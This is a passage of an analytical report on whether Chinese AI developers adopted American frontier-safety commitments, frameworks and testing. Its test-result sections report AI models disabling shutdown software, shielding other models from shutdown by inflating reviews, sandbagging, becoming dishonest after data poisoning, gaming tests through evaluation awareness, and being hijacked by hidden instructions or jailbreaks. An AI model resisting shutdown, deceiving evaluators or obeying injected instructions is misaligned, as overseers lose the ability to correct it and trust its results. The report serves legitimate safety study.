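The comparison with 2023 is useful but imperfect. The Global AI Governance Initiative came before the Bletchley text, while the domestic commitments came seven months after Seoul, when their drafters could read the foreign version. The only similarity is that Chinese actors issued their own document before signing the foreign one. MiniMax and 01.AI did this, but Zhipu signed Seoul first. If the domestic commitments were a step towards Seoul, only two of the sixteen domestic signatories that had not already signed Seoul had done so by the Paris summit. Singer had hoped the summit would bring in more.

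The Chinese text does not mention Seoul. If its drafters had a political reason to present ideas as home-grown, this omission is weak evidence that they did not use the Seoul text. A comparison then has to rely on traces they had no reason to hide, such as the order of the promises.

### From pledge to regulation

Singer thinks the alliance's role gives the commitments more weight than an ordinary industry pledge. In *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance*, Luong and Arnold (2021) describe such alliances as platforms that China's leadership set up, as part of its AI strategy, to bring companies, universities and local governments together.

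The alliance had earlier drafted a pledge on industry self-discipline. Its opening was general. In DigiChina's translation, *Chinese AI Alliance Drafts Self-Discipline 'Joint Pledge'* (2019), signatories would help build an "inclusive and shared, fair and orderly" environment for AI. New America's article of the same title called the draft one of the most prominent Chinese statements on AI ethics since the 2017 national plan. The alliance's members included Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and 360, but it was not clear at the time whether every member would sign.

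The later regulations were much more precise. China's internet regulator published a draft on recommendation algorithms in August 2021, and the final version took effect in March 2022. It gave users the right to turn recommendations off and required companies to enter certain algorithms in a government registry. Rules on deepfakes followed in January 2023. If the commitments of December 2024 led to regulation at the same pace, a draft would appear around February 2027. This estimate rests on a single case, and the recommendation rules covered technology that hundreds of millions of people already used.

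Sheehan gives the alliance a smaller role than Singer does. In his account, the rules began with the Party's concern about online content, first because a popular news app let algorithms choose the headlines, and then because face-swapping videos had caught the public's attention. In 2020 a magazine article about algorithms that set dangerous schedules for delivery riders angered the public, and regulators added protections for workers. Technology companies also lobbied officials and persuaded them to replace "deepfakes" with the milder "deep synthesis". Regulators asked policy analysts and technical bodies close to the government to explore interventions, so the alliance may have contributed, but the pressure for regulation came from elsewhere.

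The alliance's pledge can therefore be an early sign of officials' thinking without causing their actions. If binding rules on frontier AI did grow out of the 2024 commitments, some ideas from Seoul might enter Chinese law, probably those the alliance kept, such as testing before release and public information about models. Thresholds and a duty to stop would have to come from another source or a later revision. The July 2025 revision added a line about misuse in high-risk settings but still no threshold.

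### What shared wording can prove

The shared terms and the order of the promises make it likely that someone who helped write the Chinese commitments worked from an international text or a text closely based on one. The wording is weak evidence about the individual companies, because they signed a document prepared by an alliance close to a ministry. Seventeen companies adopting the same text at once looks more like a domestic initiative than seventeen separate decisions to follow American laboratories. DeepSeek's signature shows that it accepted the alliance's text, but its managers may never have read the Seoul text. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed both texts.

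Showing an American cause is harder still. Chinese drafters probably used the White House list, the Seoul text or both, but the Seoul text also drew on the Hiroshima code, so not every shared idea needs an American origin. Chinese thinking about these risks had also been developing. Singer and colleagues trace concern among Chinese technical experts to the late 2010s, and in 2021 a body under the Ministry of Science and Technology called for AI to remain under human control. The American list plausibly supplied the wording and the selection of practices, but we cannot tell from the Chinese commitments whether the alliance would otherwise have written a similar pledge in its own words, a weaker one, or none.

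Shared wording is weakest as evidence of conduct, partly because outsiders can check so little of what the Chinese text requires. Seoul signatories had to publish a framework by a known date, so anyone could see whether they had done so. The main duties in the Chinese text are to name a leader, form a team and test models, all of which happen inside the company. The Chinese signatories also promised to disclose their safety measures, but the text set no date and required no particular document. Concordia AI found in early 2025 that it was still unclear how companies would carry out the pledges. For some time, the public record would look much the same whether or not a company kept its promises.

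## Checking whether promises became company rules

A pledge becomes a company rule when someone inside the company has to act on it. Outsiders can look for three signs of this. First, the company publishes a framework with risk thresholds, so anyone can check later releases against them. Second, it names the person or committee that can stop a launch. Third, it publishes safety results with each model, because a single report may only mean that one team had time to write it.

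These tests come from the Seoul text and American practice, and they miss some of what Chinese companies do. Reviewers for the *AI Safety Index* (2025), a twice-yearly report card from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, commended Chinese developers for practices that their government requires, such as labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. The reviewers thought these rules gave Chinese firms stronger baseline accountability than Western firms on some indicators. A Chinese company could therefore obey many safety rules and still fail all three tests. The tests are still the right ones here because the question is whether Chinese developers have adopted practices that American companies began.

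### The July 2025 disclosures

The Chinese commitments of December 2024 set no deadline for companies to show anything. The main source for the claim that companies reported on them anyway is a reader's comment on the newsletter edition of the AI Frontiers article on Chinese AI safety. According to the comment, DeepSeek and other major companies disclosed in July 2025 how they had implemented the commitments. The comment links to a page on the website of CAICT, the think tank that announced the commitments. Their revised text appeared the same month under CnAISDA, China's network of AI safety institutions.

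The reader objected to two statements in the article, which Elmgren, Singer and Guest published in October 2025. They wrote that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from a second round of the domestic commitments. The reader called this highly misleading. The reader said the second round was only the industry alliance's plan for follow-up work, which no company had signed yet because it described future tasks.

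If no company had signed the revised text, DeepSeek's absence means nothing. The text gives the reader's account limited support, because it mostly repeats the December promises, with slightly more on frontier risks and international cooperation, and does not look much like a list of tasks. However, companies that had just reported on one set of promises had little reason to sign nearly the same set within weeks. A dated list of signatories would show whether any had signed, but neither the article nor the comment quotes one. Without it, DeepSeek's absence is poor evidence that the company was backing away from its pledge.

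The disclosures don't rebut the statement about Seoul, because they concern a different promise. A company could truthfully report that it had kept every promise in the Chinese text and still have no threshold at which it would withhold a model. It would also be reporting on itself to the organisation that arranged the pledge.

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework by the French summit of February 2025 is easier to check. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which collected evidence until 3 June 2026, found no such framework from Z.ai, almost sixteen months after the deadline.

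### A framework from a research institute

The most detailed Chinese framework of 2025 came from outside the main model companies. In July, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which sets out how to monitor and manage the risks of frontier systems. They then applied it to various Chinese and foreign models and published the analysis.

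The framework follows the general form that American developers set in 2023, in which a developer commits to a procedure for finding and managing severe risks. The borrowing is clearer in the accompanying tests. Before these tests, according to AI Frontiers, Chinese work had engaged little with strategic deception or the spread of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic, saw the Shanghai results as a move towards British and American practice.

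This is good evidence that foreign safety practice reached Chinese researchers, but weaker evidence that it reached companies. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, calls the framework detailed but does not count the laboratory as a frontier developer. Shanghai AI Laboratory also has no power to make Alibaba or DeepSeek follow the framework, though it can offer them a template with Chinese authors. If officials and executives prefer ideas with domestic roots, as Singer argues, the Chinese authorship could matter a good deal. A company that adopted the Shanghai process would be adopting a partly foreign practice indirectly, perhaps without citing a foreign document.

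### The July 2026 grades

For its 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine developers in six areas. The panel included Zeng Yi, one of the Chinese figures who had endorsed the Seoul commitments. The table gives the American and Chinese companies' overall results and their grades in the two areas closest to the three tests.

| Developer | Country | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks |
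|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | US | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | US-owned, based in London | C (2.01) | C+ | C |
| Meta | US | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | China | D- (0.88) | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- (0.87) | F | D- |
| xAI | US | F (0.65) | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | F | F |

The institute gives OpenAI an overall grade of C+ in its text but C in its table. The ninth company, Mistral of France, came last with 0.33.

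All five US-owned companies had published a framework, and none of the three Chinese ones had. The overall grades split less clearly by country. xAI had a framework but still ranked below Z.ai and Alibaba, partly because it hadn't defined who makes the decisions or linked crossing a threshold to a decision about release.

Z.ai and Alibaba avoided an F for safety frameworks because they had signed commitments and because the reviewers could see that they had dedicated safety teams. Alibaba has one in its Qwen model group and another in its security department. The Chinese commitments call for specialised teams, so this is some evidence that companies have kept part of those commitments, although they may have had such teams before they signed. The reviewers gave less weight to the signatures, which one of them dismissed as "generic and used only as a reference".

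The grades measure disclosure as much as safety. A company that tests thoroughly but publishes nothing would get an F for risk assessment, because the reviewers would have nothing to assess. Z.ai answered the institute's questionnaire, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. DeepSeek's overall grade had fallen from D in the previous edition, and Z.ai's had fallen from D to D-. But the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use between editions, so the lower grades don't necessarily mean that either company had become more careless.

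The institute thought that all three Chinese companies' ratings mostly reflected Chinese regulation "rather than independent safety leadership". If so, much of the credit they earned is due to their own government's rules and would be weak evidence of American influence.

### Safety results published with models

SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, tried to count how often Chinese developers publish safety results by reviewing 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Seven of the nine had signed the Chinese commitments, ByteDance through its cloud business. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, the firm found specific safety results for 31 models, but the results were available at or before launch for only nine of those (1.1 percent of all releases). It found no safety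 disclosure for 813 models.

SemiAnalysis defined a result fairly generously. It counted tests for toxic output, privacy, refusals and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), as long as the company reported a specific result for a named model. It did not count a general statement that the company had trained the model to be safe.

The 1.1 percent figure includes releases from 2021 and 2022, before American developers had frontier frameworks, and it counts each size and version of a flagship model separately. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers, who also release many minor models. A single total for almost six years also cannot show whether disclosure improved after December 2024, which matters most here. Counting only each company's strongest model, year by year and in both countries, would be much more informative.

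Most of these problems don't affect another of the firm's findings, that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests of dangerous capabilities across cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. Leading American companies have published system cards for some of their major launches, but their safety testing has gaps too. The Future of Life Institute found that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety tests, and that none had run trials measuring how much its current flagship model helps people do harm.

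### Tests that nobody outside can see

Chinese companies may test more than they publish. In September 2025, the South China Morning Post reported, citing one person familiar with the matter, that DeepSeek had internally evaluated its models for frontier risks (*DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says*). Chang and Hsiao noted that the evaluation's scope and timing remained unknown, and suggested that Beijing's caution gives companies a reason to keep such findings confidential (*DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*).

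That December, DeepSeek released V3.2, a model it described as slightly behind the best American ones. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* pointed out that the model's system card did not mention any pre-release safety tests. Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, acknowledged that DeepSeek might have run tests without reporting them. He thought V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, but saw no excuse for skipping the tests, since nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. He also worried that DeepSeek's silence would strengthen the case for American companies to cut corners, which would mean bad practice was spreading from China to the US.

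By then DeepSeek's pledge to red-team its models before release was a year old. Either it had broken the pledge or it had tested its models without publishing the results, which the Chinese text permits. The *Emergency response measures* essay puts the chance that DeepSeek secretly runs state-of-the-art tests for dangerous capabilities at less than one in five. That is one person's guess, though a reasonable one, because companies with good results usually find a way to tell a sceptical audience. However, if officials do discourage publication, a Chinese company's silence is weaker evidence that it skipped the tests than a US company's would be.

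Officials have some test results that the public lacks. CAICT tested fifteen models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025 but anonymised most of the findings it reported, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Such tests might make companies more careful, but they don't meet the standard of published results, and a foreign observer cannot use them to tell a diligent company from a negligent one.

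### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek posted a summary of its policy for managing systemic AI risks to the transparency section of its website. Unlike the company's earlier explanation of how its models work and how it trains them, the summary includes risk tiers, conditions for release and a body that must approve certain releases. The fullest account is Liu (刘) (2026), *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (roughly, "DeepSeek publishes AI risk policy; open-sourcing its strongest models will face stricter review"), in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

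DeepSeek covers four risks, worded much as they are in European documents: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It treats risk as depending on a model's capabilities, how the model tends to behave, what resources it can use, and where it runs. For example, it distinguishes a model that can deceive people but shows no tendency to do so from one that also tends to deceive.

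For each of the four risks, DeepSeek compares a new model with reference models and puts it in one of three tiers. The table combines Liu's account with one from the technology news site ITHome, which paraphrases the definitions closely.

| Tier | The model's capability in the risk area | What DeepSeek requires |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety assessments. DeepSeek may then offer the model as a service and publish its weights |
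| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | Analysis against red lines, strict safeguards and explicit approval. Before publishing weights, DeepSeek also tests the model without guardrails and considers a staged release |
| L3 | At or above the global frontier | Analysis against red lines. The weights stay private unless DeepSeek can show a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the red line, and records this internally |

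DeepSeek's server-side filters are not included with the weights, so a test that uses them overstates the safety of the downloaded model. DeepSeek therefore assesses its web and programming services separately from its weight releases. Liu reports that every model intended for open release must be tested without the filters in all four risk areas, whereas ITHome mentions this test only for L2. Neither Liu nor ITHome mentions testing a model after someone has retrained it to stop refusing harmful requests.

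An ethics committee supervises the policy and must approve any model in L2 or above before DeepSeek publishes its weights. The committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two deputies, drawn from management, safety, legal, policy, model development, product and operations. It can also invite outside experts. Some members will have worked on the model they are judging, or will need it to sell. Still, outsiders can identify the committee as the decision-maker, even though Liu lists its members' departments and not their names.

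DeepSeek now goes well beyond the Chinese commitments. It has thresholds of a kind, covers catastrophic misuse and says it will not release a model if the risk is unacceptable. The Chinese commitments included none of these. But the reported promise covers only release, whereas the Seoul text also bars a company from developing a model whose risk it cannot bring below the threshold. DeepSeek's promise therefore seems not to cover a dangerous model that it keeps in-house, running on its own servers with access to its own code.

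The policy partly meets the test of a published framework and largely meets the test of an identifiable decision-maker, but it does much less to meet the test of published results. For an L3 model, DeepSeek must record its reasoning internally, which makes it no easier for outsiders to check. The company has also published only a summary, and accounts of it do not explain where the red lines are. Liu adds that it is not yet clear whether companies will follow such rules when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

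### A gate that moves with the frontier

DeepSeek's tiers rank a model by how it compares with its rivals rather than by the harm it could do. If a fixed threshold were the ability to guide a novice through making a nerve agent, a model that crossed it in 2026 would still cross it in 2028. Under DeepSeek's tiers, the same model could be L3 one year, L2 the next and L1 after that without changing.

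If anyone can already download a model that is good at hacking, publishing a slightly worse one adds little danger. A strict fixed threshold would then lose DeepSeek users without protecting anyone. For cyberattacks, defenders may also have already used stronger closed models to find and fix many of the flaws such a model could exploit. I expect this argument to be weaker for biological weapons, because knowing about a pathogen sooner does not get anyone vaccinated.

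One careless release loosens the rule for every developer that reasons this way. If Moonshot published the weights of a model with alarming biological knowledge, DeepSeek could treat any weaker model as L1 and skip the analysis against red lines. DeepSeek's model might be cheaper to run or easier to retrain than Moonshot's, so it could give more people access to that knowledge.

L3, the strictest tier, may rarely apply. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese models about six to seven months behind American ones. If DeepSeek stays six months behind in every risk area, a model it finishes in July will be as dangerous as the American frontier was in January. But DeepSeek compares the model with July's frontier, so it classifies the model as L2, or as L1 if another company has already published something stronger. As long as the lag lasts, no DeepSeek model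 reaches L3, however dangerous it is. Only the red lines in L2 could then stop a release, and their value depends on where DeepSeek has drawn them.

In November 2026, the leading Chinese model scored 47 on a general index of ability and the leading American model scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. But DeepSeek sets its tiers separately for each risk, and a model that trails in general ability could match the frontier in a specific area such as manipulation.

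Because DeepSeek's L3 threshold moves with the frontier, American companies can also influence when DeepSeek reaches it. Liu describes the L3 benchmark as the level of frontier models that developers offer through controlled channels. If that excludes models still inside a laboratory, an American company that held back its best model for testing would keep the benchmark lower, and DeepSeek would reach L3 sooner. US safety practice would then affect Chinese practice without being copied. A general American slowdown might have less effect, because Chinese developers learn a great deal from American models and would, ChinaTalk expects, slow down as well.

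### Comparison with Anthropic's framework

The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, now in its third version, its highest grade for safety frameworks. The reviewers praised the policy's definitions, thresholds, risk tiers and accounts of how harm might occur. A Responsible Scaling Officer is accountable for the policy, and Anthropic has committed to having third parties check that it follows its procedures and review its risk reports. DeepSeek has a committee instead of an officer, and its only reported provision for outside review is the option to invite experts.

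Anthropic's thresholds are mostly qualitative, which the reviewers criticised, but they are based on the danger a model poses. Anthropic once promised to pause on its own if it could not make a model safe enough, and now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI has also left itself room to adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently. So these American companies consider their rivals when deciding whether to keep a safeguard, while DeepSeek does so earlier, when deciding how closely to examine a model.

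Relative thresholds exist outside China too. The *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a policy hosted by the American research organisation METR, requires certain protections for unreleased weights but exempts models weaker than every open-weight model on the market. DeepSeek differs in basing its whole system on the comparison, which suits a company that intends to keep publishing its weights. This looks like the adaptation for fit that Ansari and colleagues describe.

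### The other Chinese companies

Of the seven main Chinese developers, only DeepSeek has a published risk policy recorded in these sources. Z.ai and Alibaba had none in June 2026. AI Frontiers found that MiniMax, which joined the Seoul commitments in February 2025, had not fulfilled them by that October. The Future of Life Institute did not grade Moonshot, Tencent or ByteDance, so there is less evidence on their internal rules. SemiAnalysis did include all three in its count, and found no frontier text model with a full set of dangerous-capability tests.

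Signing a foreign pledge seems to have been neither necessary nor sufficient for a Chinese company to write down its rules. Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments first, in May 2024, but had published no framework two years later. DeepSeek did not sign them but published a framework in December 2026, so something other than a pledge probably led it to publish.

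## Checking whether the models behave more safely

Outsiders can test a company's models, usually without its cooperation, to check how they behave separately from what the company publishes. A company can publish a careful risk policy and then release a model that helps people break into hospitals, or it can train its model to refuse such requests and publish nothing.

Tests can show whether models have come to behave more safely, but they reveal less about why, except where testers use methods that clearly came from abroad. A Chinese developer may, for example, train a model to follow instructions simply because customers won't pay for an agent that damages their files.

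### How the tests work

Evaluators measure what a model can do separately from what it will do when asked. A model with little knowledge of biology may be safer than a highly capable one that refuses nine in ten dangerous requests. A low score on dangerous knowledge may therefore reflect a weak model rather than any work to make it safer.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US Commerce Department, ran a typical test of refusal in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It wrote 30 requests for help with hacking and gave each an openly malicious purpose, because similar requests often come up in legitimate security work. Other AI models graded the answers. CAISI also measured how much relevant detail each answer contained, since a model can agree to help and then offer nothing useful. It then repeated the test with public jailbreaks.

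Evaluators can test for dangerous knowledge with questions that have known answers, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure. They can test hacking ability more directly by giving the model a real flaw to exploit. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser and scores how far the model gets with each.

Deception is harder to test, because a false answer may be an honest mistake. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a Shanghai AI Laboratory report, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) count a statement as dishonest if it contradicts the model's own beliefs and is meant to make a person believe it. A tester can look for this by asking a question neutrally, then asking it again when the model has a reason to lie. The report also covers sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly in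 an evaluation, often to avoid more oversight.

In a shutdown test, the model works on an ordinary task and learns that a program is about to switch it off. The tester counts how often the model disables the program. Evaluators also test whether a model could copy itself to another machine, partly by checking the separate skills it would need. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that even a perfect score on the institute's benchmark for those skills would not necessarily mean that a model could copy itself in practice, or that it would try.

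A full assessment of an open-weight model would test it behind its developer's filters, as bare weights, and with its refusals removed. CAISI ran the weights of GLM-5.2 on its own servers but did not test an altered copy, so it calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

### What Chinese testers found

In July 2025, CAICT tested fifteen coding models, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model as controllable risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, summarised the full results, which came out that November. Non-experts who described what they wanted got working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. When testers asked the models to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes, the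 models resisted only 53.7 percent of the time.

All three companies had promised seven months earlier to red-team their models, so these results are poor. But because most of the results are anonymous, outsiders cannot tell which company made the high-risk models or whether it had released them before it signed.

CAICT's next benchmark, released in February 2026, added tests of deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. The first results that year covered only AI agents that run on a user's own device. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new benchmark, and, according to AI Safety in China, it was unclear when CAICT would publish results for the rest. CAICT may not have been in a hurry, since it had ranked loss of control a medium-to-low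 priority in its November 2025 report, judging the danger severe but unlikely in the near term.

Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested for more of the extreme risks. For version 1.5 of its risk report, dated February 2026, Liu and colleagues selected eight Chinese models and five from US companies, but none from DeepSeek. In hacking exercises, models solved easy and moderately hard problems but failed at those that needed long planning, and seldom recovered from a first mistake. In an experiment on deception, corrupting 1 to 5 percent of the training data made a model dishonest in unrelated subjects. Liu and colleagues present these mainly as weaknesses of current models in general, so their summary gives little reason to think Chinese models are a special case.

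Concordia AI tracks models over time with a risk index that combines their dangerous abilities with how well their safeguards work. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which covers the first edition in 2025, the highest score of any model rose over the previous year by 50 percent for loss of control, 38 percent for biological risks, 31 percent for hacking and 17 percent for chemical risks. Scores for OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low. Scores for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose early and then fell in every area except loss of control. The steepest rises included those of xAI's Grok, an American model family, for loss of control and Tencent's Hunyuan for biological risks.

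Concordia AI's edition for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. According to AI Safety in China, Concordia launched a second version of the platform in July 2026 and reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Some of that increase may come from the new version's methods. Models also became much more capable in those months, which can raise an index of this kind even while safeguards improve.

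### Models that resist being switched off

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, published in November 2026, is the most detailed outside test of a single DeepSeek model. It covers hacking, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek paid a fee that was agreed in advance and did not depend on the outcome, and it did not review or veto the findings. A year earlier, as Transformer noted, DeepSeek had released V3.2 without reporting any safety tests.

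Concordia AI found the August version of V4 Pro substantially safer than the April version. It also found that the August model rewrote the shutdown program in 40 percent of relevant cases without guardrails (the added filters and controls) and in 12 percent with them. Attempts to bypass its safeguards lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails restored 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology.

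The same assessment rated the model's dangerous abilities below those of the best open-weight model in all five areas. Under the policy that DeepSeek published a week later, this would seem to put V4 Pro in L1, the tier that requires only ordinary safety assessments before release. So a model that resists shutdown in 40 percent of cases could be released after the lightest checks. Concordia AI found that V4 Pro has little ability to copy itself or act covertly for long, so this may be defensible in its case, but it will be less so for later models.

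A second Beijing group, Fangcun AI, got a similar figure for a different model, V4.1 Flash, without funding from DeepSeek. The model disabled shutdown software in 39 percent of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent, but in only 2 percent when testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. Because one instruction can change the result this much, percentages from different evaluators are barely comparable unless they gave the same instructions.

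American models fail such tests too. In more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, *Shutdown Resistance in LLMs* found that leading systems, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism despite instructions not to, in the worst case 97 percent of the time. Researchers from Berkeley and Santa Cruz tested whether models would protect other models from being shut down, for example by inflating their performance reviews. All seven models did, four from US companies and three from Chinese ones, according to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026). If American developers haven't solved this problem, Chinese developers have no finished solution to copy.

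In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville reviewed Chinese laboratories' technical papers and found accounts of agents that exploited network access they had been given and, in some cases, crashed internal systems. None of the papers described an agent breaking out of a properly secured test environment, but companies choose what to report in them.

### Chinese and American models side by side

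The most useful comparisons come from evaluators that tested both countries' models. CAISI tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, alongside US models. Later that summer, CAISI and UK AISI together tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with GLM-5.2 and the strongest US models. Anthropic compared Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, with its own restricted model, Mythos, which is capable of hacking. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* gives Anthropic's figures.

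| Test | What it measures | Chinese models | US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-step attack on a simulated company network (UK AISI and CAISI) | Ability | Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 | The best reached step 28.5 on average |
| Taking full control of a target, 41 attempts (UK AISI and CAISI) | Ability | Kimi K3 succeeded in none | The best succeeded in 20 on average |
| Working attacks on software flaws (Anthropic, in The Straits Times) | Ability | GLM-5.3 succeeded in 12% of attempts | Mythos succeeded in 14% |
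| Sensitive biology questions (CAISI) | Willingness | GLM-5.2 answered fewer than other Chinese models | Answered far fewer than GLM-5.2 |
| Attacks that try to take over an AI agent, adapted to each model (CAISI) | Resistance to attack | GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models | Held out longer than GLM-5.2 |
| Protecting another model from shutdown (Fortune) | Willingness | All three did it | All four did it |

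In the joint tests, the Chinese models were less dangerous because they were worse at hacking, not because their safeguards held them back. Kimi K3 attempted all kinds of offensive work and completed the whole network attack in one of ten runs. GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious requests on CAISI's list, but it never refused to develop an attack step by step when no bad intention was stated. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 refused none of its offensive tasks either.

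GLM-5.2 did better against hijacking, where an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an agent reads. Publicly available attacks never succeeded against it. Business customers would want this protection regardless of any government's views on catastrophic risk, so it is weaker evidence of copying than a refusal to discuss pathogens would be.

CAISI's comparison of refusals also favours the US models because it tested them as the public gets them, with the developers' filters switched on, but tested GLM-5.2 as bare weights. This is a fair way to find out what a malicious user could get from each model. It is a less fair measure of whether Z.ai trains its models as carefully as American companies do, because some of the American advantage comes from filters, and Z.ai may run filters on its own service too. In the ability tests, CAISI switched the US models' filters off.

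### Whether the gap narrowed after December 2024

None of these evaluators ran the same tests on leading Chinese and US models in both late 2024 and 2026, so the answer has to come from incomplete series of test results.

The evidence that the safety gap with US models is narrowing is mostly about misuse. Concordia AI's first index shows the risk scores of three Chinese model families falling from early peaks in 2025, while those of GPT and Claude stayed low throughout. Its edition for early 2026 found better misuse safeguards. DeepSeek's V4 Pro improved between April and August 2026, and with guardrails it performed at least as well as comparable open-weight models. In 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models lagged US models in security. By July 2026 it had found mixed results for a model from Z.ai, another Chinese developer, so the change may reflect differences between the two companies.

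Gaps remain in biology and manipulation. V4 Pro became much more reluctant to persuade people on harmful topics, but it still did clearly worse on manipulation than the other models Concordia AI tested, including OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. There may never have been a clear gap in how models respond to shutdown. Most likely, Chinese safeguards against misuse moved part of the way towards American ones, most visibly in 2026.

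Rising ability complicates even this modest conclusion. Suppose a developer halves the share of hacking requests that its model answers, but the model becomes four times as likely to produce a working attack when it does answer. The refusal test shows an improvement, but the model produces twice as many working attacks. A similar effect may explain why Concordia AI reported better misuse safeguards in May and much higher risk indices in August. Chinese models are also fairly close to the US frontier. CAISI (2026) estimated in April that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind it, and in October NIST, CAISI's parent agency, estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind in hacking.

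Some of the improvement in scores may also come from models that can tell they are being tested and behave better than they would in normal use. A model may also behave worse in a test because it treats an implausible scenario as a story. Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level within a few months, according to a Singapore laboratory cited in South China Morning Post's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026). Concordia AI saw frequent signs of this awareness in its shutdown tests and advised caution about those results. dnoticias.pt's *Modelo de inteligência artificial da DeepSeek resistiu a tentativas de desativação* (2026) reports a Fudan University study that found the same ability in both Chinese and Western models. If awareness has grown faster in Chinese models, their scores could have moved closer to the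 American ones with no change in how they behave outside tests.

The evaluators are not neutral either. CAISI belongs to the department that runs US chip export controls, and it has given Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking a "CCP alignment score", which measures agreement with the Chinese Communist Party (CAISI). CAICT works for a ministry that promotes Chinese AI. It says Chinese evaluations focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones focus more on frontier risks and malicious intent. In one test with Ant Group, CAICT found that 6 percent of the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 touched on sensitive categories and called this a new content security risk (ChinAI). An American tester might mark the model down for avoiding the same subjects. Anthropic competes with Z.ai. The evaluators' interests affect which tests they choose and which results they emphasize, so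 results on shutdown or hacking that both Chinese and Western testers find are more credible than either side's overall verdict.

In late 2026, some Chinese companies began using training to reduce dangerous abilities in their models. Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg that Tencent reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model before release and that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The reductions, if independent tests confirm them, will be clearer evidence of safer behaviour than a better refusal score, because people who download a model cannot easily restore a missing ability, although retraining might bring some of it back. These releases followed a Chinese government proposal to ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. American companies had by then been restricting their own hacking-capable models for months, but the timing fits a domestic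 cause at least as well as American influence.

### Shared tests as a sign of learning

The clearest foreign influence is in the testing methods. Shanghai AI Laboratory ran some of its 2025 evaluations on Inspect, British software that gives a model its task and tools and scores the outcome. CAISI also uses Inspect, having rebuilt ExploitBench in it for GLM-5.2 and run DeepSeek's V4 Pro through an agent that comes with the software.

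A shared tool matters because test scores depend heavily on the set-up. CAISI's scores on one well-known programming benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, budgets and the software around the model. When CAISI left out Z.ai's recommended instructions, GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5 to 10 percent. Inspect settles some of these choices for its users. Adopting it is closer to learning than to emulation, because a laboratory that only wanted to look responsible would not need to do this work or risk embarrassing results.

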